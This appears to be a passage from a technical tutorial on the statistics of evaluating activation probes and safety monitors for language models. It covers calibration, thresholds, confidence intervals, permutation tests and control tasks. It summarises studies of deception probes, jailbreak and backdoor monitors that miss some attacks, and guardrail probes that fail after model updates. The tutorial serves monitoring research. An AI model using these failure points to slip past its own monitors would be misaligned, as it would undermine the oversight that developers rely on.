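$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{stated}_b - \text{observed}_b\bigr| = \frac{5 + 10 + 4 + 2 + 1}{600} = 0.037$$

For a rare state, an ECE below 0.05, which researchers usually regard as good, may only show that the probe is right about the common case. Here, 500 of the responses are easy cases in the lowest bin. Among the other 100, the ones the team would look at, the average gap is 0.17.

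The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Assigning every response its bin's average probability gives the team's probe a Brier score of 0.039. The probe that always outputs 0.06 has a perfect ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.056, because the Brier score also depends on how well a probe separates cases. Replacing each bin's probability with its observed frequency would lower the team's Brier score only to 0.033. Most of the remaining score comes from bins that contain both refusals and answers.

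Binning exaggerates calibration error when there are few examples. If ten responses each have a true refusal probability of 0.5, and a probe correctly assigns 0.5 to all of them, often four or six will be refusals instead of five. The average gap between the assigned probability and the observed refusal rate is 0.12. With 1,000 responses it would be 0.013. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

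Bins can also hide errors that cancel out. For example, a probe might assign ten responses a refusal probability of 0.6 when eight are refusals, and ten others a probability of 0.8 when six are refusals. A bin containing all twenty has an average probability of 0.7 and an observed refusal rate of 0.7, so its gap is zero even though the probe is off by 0.2 in each group. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score and on log loss, the average of the $-\ln p$ penalties from the first section. It uses ECE only as a secondary check, with equal numbers of examples in each bin.

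### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Uncalibrated probes tend to be overconfident. Once a probe separates its training examples perfectly, the optimiser can keep lowering the training loss by making the weights larger, which pushes the training scores towards 0 and 1. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, but this only limits the effect.

*Platt scaling* corrects the scores with two numbers, $a$ and $c$, fitted to labelled examples that the probe wasn't trained on:

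$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a z + c)$$

Here $z$ is the probe's output before the sigmoid. With $a = 0.5$ and $c = -0.5$, $z = 3$ gives a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.95 from the raw probe. If $a$ is positive, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either.

*Isotonic regression* can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and averages neighbouring labels that are in the wrong order. Six labels in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but here it assigns a probability of 1 to the highest scores based on two examples.

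Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on probes that detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct. Across 16 combinations of four models and four writing styles, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341 for the raw probes, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression. They suspect that isotonic regression overfitted. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05. But each test set had only about 100 statements, sorted into ten bins. If the scores were spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1, so much of the remaining error may be noise.

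Calibration can also get worse on new data even when the classifier still ranks examples well. Paganelli and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will solve a maths problem. They translated 3,000 problems into nine languages, and the table gives averages over those languages for Qwen3-4B.

| Probe's training data | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.125 |
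| ten languages, same total amount | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| the tested language | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English probe ranked problems almost as well as a probe trained in the tested language, but its calibration error was four times as large. The model solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili, so the same score could correspond to very different success rates. Platt scaling on data from all the languages together reduced the English probe's ECE only to 0.099, presumably because one curve can't fit languages that need different corrections.

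### Calibrated to which label?

A person can check whether an answer to a maths problem is correct, but the labels for an internal state are proxies, so a probe calibrated to them estimates the probability of the proxy. More data and a better recalibration method would make that estimate more accurate, but would not turn it into the probability of the internal state itself.

Suppose, as in an earlier section, that the model recognised the attack in only 16 of the 24 responses labelled "adversarial". A perfectly calibrated probe now gives a new response a probability of 0.90 for that label. In 90% of such cases, a person who reads the prompt will find an attack. If the model recognises two-thirds of the attacks with this score, and never recognises an attack that isn't there, the probability that it has recognised one is

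$$0.90 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.60$$

The two-thirds figure is an average over all the attacks and may not hold at this score. The model may have recognised nearly all the attacks that score 0.90 if the probe mainly detects recognition, but only two-thirds of them or fewer if it mainly detects pasted web pages. The team's reliability table would be the same in both cases, because the team has no labels for recognition.

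Calibration can also depend on which grader assigned the labels. Qwen and Gemini graded many of the refusals in Kazei's data differently, so a probe calibrated to Qwen's grades would generally not be calibrated to Gemini's.

A threshold's false positive rate also can't be measured without labels. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) sets the threshold of a probe for memorised text so that the probe exceeds it at 10% of positions in ordinary text. The paper points out that this 10% is not a measured false positive rate, because nobody has labelled which of those positions contain memorised text.

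### Correcting for a changed prevalence

Even a probe that is well calibrated to its labels will state the wrong probabilities if the prevalence changes. Without the logarithms, the previous section's formula for log odds becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{positive})}{P(h \mid \text{negative})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a response with activation $h$ is positive and $\pi$ is the prevalence in the calibration data. If the prevalence changes to $\pi'$ and nothing else does, only the last factor changes. Dividing by the old factor and multiplying by the new one gives

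$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the team's data, 24 of 600 responses (4%) are adversarial. In actual use the prevalence might be 0.1%, which would multiply the odds that a response is adversarial by 0.024. A stated probability of 0.90, or odds of 9, would then become odds of 0.216, or a probability of 0.18.

The correction assumes that positive and negative cases each produce the same activations as before. This assumption fails in the running example if real users paste in many harmless web pages. In the calibration data, activations that score 0.90 are 216 times as common among attacks as among other responses. If harmless web pages make such activations ten times as common among the negatives, the ratio falls to 21.6 and the probability is about 0.02 instead of 0.18.

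Correcting a probe's probabilities for a change in prevalence can make them worse if the mix of prompts has changed. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests about medicines and 2% of all others, and a probe outputs exactly these probabilities. When requests about medicines rise from 10% to 50% of the traffic, the prevalence of refusals rises from 4.8% to 16%. The probe's 0.30 for requests about medicines is still right, but the correction would raise it to 0.62.

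The team also needs to know the new prevalence. A standard method estimates it by starting with the old value, correcting every probability, taking the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) combines this method with a recalibration step similar to Platt scaling. On one dataset, the ECE of one text classifier fell from 0.271 to 0.035. The baseline had no recalibration, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the prevalence. Any errors in the original probabilities also carry over into the method's results, and the method can't detect that the activations within a class have changed.

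### Setting a threshold from benign examples

A threshold set for a false positive rate doesn't need this correction or any positive examples, because that rate depends only on how negative cases score. For a 1% false positive rate, the team scores a set of benign responses and puts the threshold at the score that only the top 1% reach.

The threshold then depends on a few high-scoring examples. If it is the $k$-th highest of $n$ benign scores, the actual false positive rate on new responses from the same source follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n + 1 - k$. For a target of 1%, this gives:

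| Benign examples | Threshold | 95% range for the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th highest score | 0.7% to 1.3% |

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, used 200 clean examples and no attacks to calibrate a monitor that flags prompts whose activations change unusually from one layer to the next. They left out each clean example in turn, refitted the step that combines the layers, and scored the omitted example. They then set the threshold at the score that 10% of the clean examples exceeded.

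On new clean prompts, the false positive rate ranged from 12.5% to 15.7% across the four models. With 200 examples and a target of 10%, chance would usually keep it between about 6% and 14%. Three models were above that range. One possible reason is that each layer's averages and standard deviations still came from all 200 examples, including the one left out. That would make the clean examples look slightly more typical than new prompts, and the threshold slightly too low.

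Benign examples don't show how many attacks the monitor will miss. With thresholds set in the same way, Min and colleagues' monitor caught 92% to 100% of one kind of role-play jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training), but 65.5% to 99% of jailbreaks that add an optimised string of characters. When an attacker hid malicious code in a programming question, the monitor caught 100% of the attacks on one model and 43% on another. The developer would have seen an acceptable false positive rate in every case.

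The method also fails if the supposedly clean examples aren't clean. Two of the deliberately corrupted models gave the attacker's intended output even on ordinary prompts. Their activations on clean and attack prompts nearly overlapped, and about 77% of the attacks got through. Min and colleagues left these two models out of their main averages.

### A threshold for responses, taken from tokens

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error of this kind in the released code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe. The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens. To limit false alarms to 1%, the code should have set the threshold at the value that 1% of the benign responses' average scores exceeded. Instead, it used the value that 1% of the individual token scores from all benign responses exceeded, and compared the average score of each response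 with that.

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the published performance only by copying this step. When they corrected it, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 96% to 73.2% on the role-playing dataset. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

The correction lowered the true positive rate, so the mistaken threshold must have been too low. This may seem surprising, because single tokens vary more than averages do, and a threshold set at the top 1% of tokens should therefore be higher. Differences in response length could explain the result. Suppose 98 of 100 benign responses have 200 tokens each, none scoring above 0.3, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 0.8. The ten high-scoring tokens are only 0.05% of the 19,610 tokens, so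 the threshold for the top 1% of tokens is 0.3 or lower. That threshold flags both short responses, giving a false positive rate of at least 2%. Counting by response weights all responses equally and puts the threshold near 0.8.

After setting a threshold, the researcher can run the complete monitor on a second set of benign responses and count how many it flags, a simple check that would have caught the mistake.

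### Old thresholds on new data

A check on benign examples is reliable only for similar data. The 10% threshold in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* held on new text from the same collection. On other data, the share of positions where the probe's score exceeded the threshold ranged from 3.8% in answers with many numbers to 12.7% in chat instructions.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes without knowing exactly what users would send. They minimised a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions. The validation data contained only short prompts, but the test data also included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding large amounts of code to a request.

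| How the probe combines its token scores | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| averages all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| adds up the highest scores from 20 sets of weights | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| takes the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

All three probes had acceptable false positive rates on short prompts. In a long prompt, averaging the token scores dilutes a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum score instead makes false alarms more likely as the prompt gets longer. If each harmless token has a one in a million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues chose the third design for their further experiments.

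Some methods come with a statistical guarantee. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses such a method to certify false positive rates for probes that predict when a robot will fail at a task. The procedure could not certify a threshold on 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target rate, which is useful to know before deployment. The guarantee requires new cases to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. It therefore doesn't cover tasks absent from the calibration data.

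### Old thresholds on updated models

Developers also update models after training probes on them. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts on one version of a model, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version.

Moving a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, but lowered the AUROC by only 0.006. On a later update of the instruction-tuned model, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value and the true positive rate from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell by 0.004.

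A shift in the scores can change the false positive rate at a fixed threshold without changing their ranking. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 1% of them exceed a threshold of 2.33. If an update adds 1 to every score, benign and harmful, the AUROC stays the same but 9% of benign scores exceed the threshold. If the standard deviation of the benign scores also rises to 1.2, 13% do. Shire and Kim used the changes in the mean and standard deviation to reconstruct the new false positive rates for 63 combinations of update and layer. The reconstructed change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% when they used the mean alone.

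The rate at least doubled in 8 of the first 9 main tests, most of which covered the change from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. In another 9 tests, mostly of later updates, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so later updates aren't necessarily safer.

A developer can restore the false positive rate by scoring the stored benign prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold. In the first nine tests, this brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. But it doesn't restore detection. On Mistral-7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold, because it was flagging far more prompts overall, and 35.1% with the new one.

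Shire and Kim also tried setting the threshold from unlabelled traffic by keeping the share of prompts above it constant. This works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When they raised that share from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of those above the threshold. The false positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and on one of the two datasets the probe detected only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts.

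Sometimes an update damages the ranking of examples near the threshold, and then no new threshold can help. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on compressed and fine-tuned versions of two models. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the median loss of AUROC was 0.014, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate was 0.117. The recall figures are rough because each probe had at most about 150 negative test examples, so a 1% rate allowed a single false alarm.

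## What a small labelled set can show

Only 24 of the team's 600 labels are "adversarial". A probe can fit so few examples perfectly without learning anything about attacks, and recall measured on 24 cases can easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Why a probe can fit random labels

Suppose a researcher has 100 activations of 8,192 numbers each and labels them by tossing a coin. A probe that outputs exactly +1 for heads and −1 for tails has to satisfy 100 equations:

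$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \qquad (i = 1, \dots, 100)$$

A linear probe on 8,192-dimensional activations has 8,193 unknowns, the weights and the bias. Fitting it to 100 labelled examples gives only 100 equations, so a solution exists for any set of labels, unless some examples' activations are exact combinations of others'. The probe will therefore classify all 100 training examples correctly even if the labels are random.

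The same thing happens on paper with three dots that don't lie on one line. There are eight ways to colour them red or blue, and a straight line can separate the colours in all eight. With four dots, it can do so in at most 14 of the 16 ways. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) gives the general count, which goes back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. For $n$ points in general position and $d$ adjustable numbers, including the bias, the share of labellings that a linear classifier can separate is

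$$2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

This probability is 1 when $n$ is no larger than $d$, and exactly one half when $n = 2d$. For large $d$, it drops sharply from almost 1 to almost 0 around that point, as *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains. With activations of 2,048 numbers, a probe could therefore fit random labels on up to about 4,000 examples. Kazei's compression to 16 numbers makes a perfect fit to 549 random labels practically impossible, though the probe can still overfit less severely.

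Held-out examples expose this kind of memorising, but how precise the score is depends on how many of them there are.

### Intervals for a proportion

Suppose a probe is right on 18 of 20 held-out responses. The textbook 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which runs from 77% to 103%. If the probe had been right on all 20, the same formula would give an interval of zero width, as though the probe could never fail. The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems:

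$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 18 out of 20 it runs from 70% to 97%, and for 20 out of 20 from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With several hundred examples, the choice of interval makes little difference. For a classifier that found 264 of 300 cases, for example, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%, and the textbook formula gives 84.3% to 91.7%.

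| Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 89% to 91% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many examples.

These intervals assume that the examples are independent, and related examples provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In *PRISM* (2026), which selects probes for unsafe behaviour in models that use tools, each model wrote 2,560 validation responses, but they came from only 11 families of scenarios. In one case all the unsafe responses, and so all the evidence about recall, came from a single family. To get an interval, the researchers used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws 11 families at random with replacement and recalculates the score each time. A draw misses any given family with probability $(10/11)^{11}$, or 35%,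 and 3,491 of the 10,000 draws contained no unsafe responses, so balanced accuracy could not be calculated for them.

### How many negatives a low false positive rate takes

A probe with a true false positive rate of 1% has a $0.99^n$ probability of raising no false alarms on $n$ negative examples. This probability falls below 5% at $n = 299$. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a team therefore needs 299 negatives with no false alarms, using a threshold it fixed beforehand on other data. With one false alarm, it needs 473 negatives.

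If an event never occurs in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used an exact version of this bound when testing whether models can report an emotion injected into their activations. In 106 of 108 conditions, there was no trial out of 120 in which the model named the emotion but couldn't also identify it from its own altered text, so the upper bound on the rate of such reports was 2.5%. The other two conditions each had one such trial, which raised the bound to 3.9%.

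An earlier section described a monitor for attacks with a prevalence of 0.1%. For most of its alarms to be correct, its false positive rate had to be below about 0.09%. To show this, the team would need to test the monitor on 3,328 non-adversarial responses without a false alarm. The team has only 576, which could at best show that the rate is below 0.52%.

### Four adversarial cases per model

The team's two candidate probes, A and B, caught 3 and 21 of the 24 adversarial responses. The 95% Wilson intervals for their detection rates are 4% to 31% for A and 69% to 96% for B, so 24 cases are enough to prefer B but too few to tell whether it misses 5% of attacks or 30%.

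Leave-one-model-out testing splits these cases into six groups of about four. With four cases, recall on one model can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a result of 3 out of 4 has a confidence interval from 30% to 95%. If the probe's true recall were 50% on every model, the team would still have an 89% chance of seeing recall of 25% or lower on at least one model, and a 32% chance of seeing 100% on at least one. The team could easily conclude that the probe "works on model 2 but not on model 5" when its true recall is the same on both.

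If the classifier caught 36 of 40 adversarial responses from each model, the interval for each model's detection rate would run from 77% to 96%. The six models would need 240 adversarial responses in total. Only 4% of responses are currently adversarial, so the team would have to collect 6,000 responses to find that many, and it would do better to search for attacks.

When two classifiers label the same cases, only the cases that exactly one of them gets right are evidence of which is better. If there are $k$ of these and all favour the same classifier, the two-sided probability of that happening by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^k$. This is below 0.05 when $k$ is at least 6. If a probe caught the same 21 attacks as B plus two more, $k$ would be only 2 and the probability would be 0.5.

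Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, planned a comparison of language models' behaviour in this way. The study made 330 comparisons, so it used a strict limit of 0.001, which requires $k$ to be at least 11. If one model shows a behaviour on 30% of items and another never does, the chance of finding at least 11 differences is 1.7% with 20 items and 92% with 50. The study used 100 items per category.

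### Nested cross-validation

The intervals so far apply to a probe whose settings were fixed in advance. Reporting the best of many layers inflates the score, and the inflation can be large on a small set. Suppose 29 layers contain no information about the label, and the researcher tests each on 20 held-out responses. Each layer has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the layers were independent, there would be a 45% chance that at least one did so. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true chance is lower than 45%, though still above 2%.

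Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated gene data with 40 samples, 20 in each class, and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. For each dataset, they chose the classifier settings with the lowest cross-validation error and reported that error. The reported error was below 30% in 38% of the datasets, although the classifiers were no better than chance on new data.

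*Nested cross-validation* moves the choice of settings inside the test. For the team it would work like this:

1. Set aside one fifth of the responses.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other four fifths, at every layer, and note the best layer.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all four fifths, and score it once on the responses set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other fifths and average the five scores.

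With 29 layers, this means training 585 probes. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including the search for a layer, rather than a probe at one layer. In Varma and Simon's simulations, this score was very close to the error on new data. The step-by-step procedure for leaving out models works on the same principle.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, repeated the exercise with different sample sizes. Ordinary cross-validation was still visibly biased at 1,000 examples, while nested cross-validation was unbiased at every size. Selecting features using all the data added considerably more bias than tuning did. A probe researcher makes that mistake by using all 600 labelled responses to pick the most promising neurons and only then cross-validating.

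Vabalas and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism. Larger studies reported lower accuracy, and sample size alone explained 49% of the variation in accuracy. Biased validation could produce this pattern, but so could researchers not publishing small studies that failed.

The reported selection bias in probing is often small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of twelve layers with a layer chosen on other data, and accuracy differed by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no inflation, with AUROCs of 0.905 nested and 0.910 ordinary on one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 on another. But its ordinary runs used one fixed setting instead of the best one, so the comparison couldn't have revealed much. Luck can add little to the best layer's score when many layers share a strong signal, but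 it can add much more when the signal is weak and there are 24 positives.

### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* measures how well a procedure does when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, reruns everything, and records the score. After $B$ shuffles the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

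With 200 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

A shuffled-label control has to include the choice of layer. When Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels in their study of answers to medical questions, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, which looks like chance, but the best layer reached up to 0.622. Anyone who reports the best layer should compare its score with the best-layer score from the shuffled runs. The study's real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, still above 0.622.

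Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones, using 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". To account for choosing the best of 29 layers, Vicidomini ran the search 200 more times with labels swapped within randomly chosen pairs, scanning every layer each time and keeping the highest AUROC. These maxima averaged 0.588, and 5% of them exceeded 0.664. The maximum with the real labels was 0.938, so choosing the best layer can't explain it.

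*Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw a benchmark during training, also subtracts a baseline. Its statistic is the largest lead that the probe has at any layer over a classifier using only nuisance features:

$$T = \max_{\ell}\left[\text{BA}_\ell - \text{BA}_{\text{nuisance}}\right]$$

where BA is balanced accuracy. Both terms are recalculated after every shuffle.

Nested cross-validation with 200 shuffles would require the team to train 117,000 probes. *Excess Separability* avoids this by using least-squares regression instead of logistic regression. The held-out predictions of least-squares regression are a fixed matrix times the labels, so each shuffle needs only one multiplication per layer, and a thousand shuffles take seconds on a laptop.

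A probe can have a low p-value and still perform poorly. In one of Dingeto's tests, the method identified the hidden answer only 42% of the time, with a p-value below 0.001. Nor does a high p-value show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak or the dataset too small. After training that removed hazardous knowledge from a model, Dingeto's method scored 0.300 with a p-value of 0.086. This result is informative because the same method scored 0.751 on a control where the knowledge should have been readable, and an equivalence test put the 0.300 score within a small margin of the level for unknown questions.

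### A hundred items and 8,192 inputs

Jalal-Kamali's study also includes a probe in the situation described at the start of this section. The 100 items were requests whose framing mildly conflicts with values that developers commonly train into models, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B answered 58 of them and replied to the other 42 with a clarifying question. Other language models labelled each response as one or the other by majority vote. The probe had to predict the label from the activation at the last token of the prompt, which consists of 8,192 numbers.

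Jalal-Kamali scored the probe by five-fold cross-validation, chose the penalty on large weights in a nested loop, and reran the procedure on 200 shuffles of the labels at each of 20 layers. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at the first layer, rose to between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, and peaked at 0.866. From layer 16 onwards, the probe scored higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, which gives a p-value of about 0.005, the lowest possible with that many shuffles.

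The nested loop chose the penalty but not the layer, so the peak score is slightly optimistic, though it can't be by much, since all the later layers scored within a few points of it. Sampling error matters more, because 87 correct out of 100 has a Wilson interval of 79% to 92%. The shuffled runs were also compared layer by layer. The simplest correction for testing 20 layers multiplies each p-value by 20, which turns 0.005 into 0.10. A test that used the best layer of each shuffled run wouldn't need this correction, and a score of 0.866 would very probably pass it.

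So luck is a poor explanation, and something in these activations does correlate with the labels. Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had not written any of the responses, and it reached 0.72. Requests that drew a clarifying question were already more ambiguous, and any competent model represents that ambiguity. The small model's probe therefore achieved more than half of the large model's lead over chance, even though the small model's own decisions had nothing to do with the labels. The remaining 14 points may reflect the large model's decision, or just a better representation of the prompt.

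The labels also add some uncertainty. The judges' agreement on these unmodified requests had a kappa of only 0.53, and shuffling cannot correct wrong labels.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many places, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to seem responsive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers took BERT, an early language model from Google, replaced all its trained weights with random numbers, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe on the activations still told positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

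Part of this has the same explanation as the salmon result. In a separate analysis of the same activations, some correlations with sentiment were significant only because nobody had corrected for the number tested. The probe succeeded for a different reason. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different lists of numbers, and averaging over a sentence preserves much of the information about which words it contained, so the probe works much like a text-only baseline.

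This suggests comparing a probe with probes on untrained copies of the same network instead of with guessing. The researchers made this comparison using 100 random copies and 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer, although the trained model began to do better in the later layers. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish only the middle layers from the random copies. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies in this test kept the model's trained word embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%.

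The team can easily check the score on its 540 reasoning responses and 36 refusals by training a probe on a copy of the model with random weights. An untrained network can't decide to refuse, so if this probe separates the two groups just as well, the original score is no evidence about a decision. If the probe on the random copy scores higher, a probe can get the information from the words, but the trained model may still represent it. The small Llama was a harder test of the same kind because it represents the prompt's meaning.

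### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the problem of probes memorising labels. They worked with probes that label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

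| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score about the same on the real task, but the neural network could have got its score largely by memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of by real-task score can also reverse their order. In the model studied, the first layer scored 0.6 points higher than the second on the real task but was 5.4 points less selective.

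This differs from shuffling labels one example at a time, which makes the held-out labels unpredictable. In a control task, a probe can predict the held-out labels if it has memorised the right feature of the examples, so the task exposes memorisation that cross-validation rewards. If the team's six models all answered the same 100 prompts, its control task would give each prompt a random label, shared by all responses to it. Under the team's shuffled cross-validation, most of the other responses to a held-out example's prompt are in the training data, so a probe that recognises prompts could do well. If it does, the 93% may also be partly due to recognising prompts.

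A control task only makes sense if training and test data share the thing to be memorised. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) keeps every test word out of the training data, so it doesn't use one. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control probe did worse than a constant guess on tasks with no overlap. Its score was negative, so selectivity came out higher than the real score.

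*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations taken from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether an activation will help the model when transplanted into a direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label. All 50 probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

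### Why a confound passes all of these tests

All 24 adversarial prompts contained a pasted web page and none of the others did, so a probe that detects web pages passes every test so far. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with web pages as well as their link with attacks, so the page detector easily beats the shuffled runs. A trained network may well represent web pages more clearly than a random one. When each prompt gets a random label, a page detector can't predict the labels better than chance, so its selectivity is high.

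| Test | What it randomises | What it can rule out | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| shuffled labels, one layer | labels | luck at that layer | luck in choosing the layer |
| shuffled labels, best layer each time | labels | luck, including the choice of layer | anything real that varies with the label |
| untrained network | the model's weights | words passing through any network of this design | anything the trained network extracts from the text |
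| control task | labels, one per word or prompt | a probe that memorises words or prompts | any general property that varies with the label |

Each test removes a relationship and measures whether the score drops. If two properties both vary with the label, none of these tests can show which one the score depended on.

The team can control for a confound it has identified by shuffling labels only among responses that are alike in that respect. In an earlier example, models 1 and 2 wrote 30 of the 36 refusals, and a classifier that merely recognised those two models had an AUROC of 0.77. If the team shuffles labels across all 600 responses, this classifier scores higher on the real labels than in nearly every shuffled run. If the team shuffles only within each model, models 1 and 2 keep their 30 refusals, so the classifier scores 0.77 in every run and its p-value is 1. The team can control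 for length in the same way, by shuffling separately among short and long responses. This method can't control for web pages, because all the labels within each group would be the same.

### When more labels help

The team can use extra labels to train the probe or to test it. To see which would help more, it trains the probe on a quarter, half and then all of the training responses, and scores each version on the same held-out responses. If the score is still rising, more training labels are worth having. Dingeto's method was 82% accurate after training on only 10 questions and stayed between 80% and 83% with up to 160, so further labels of that kind would have been useful only for testing.

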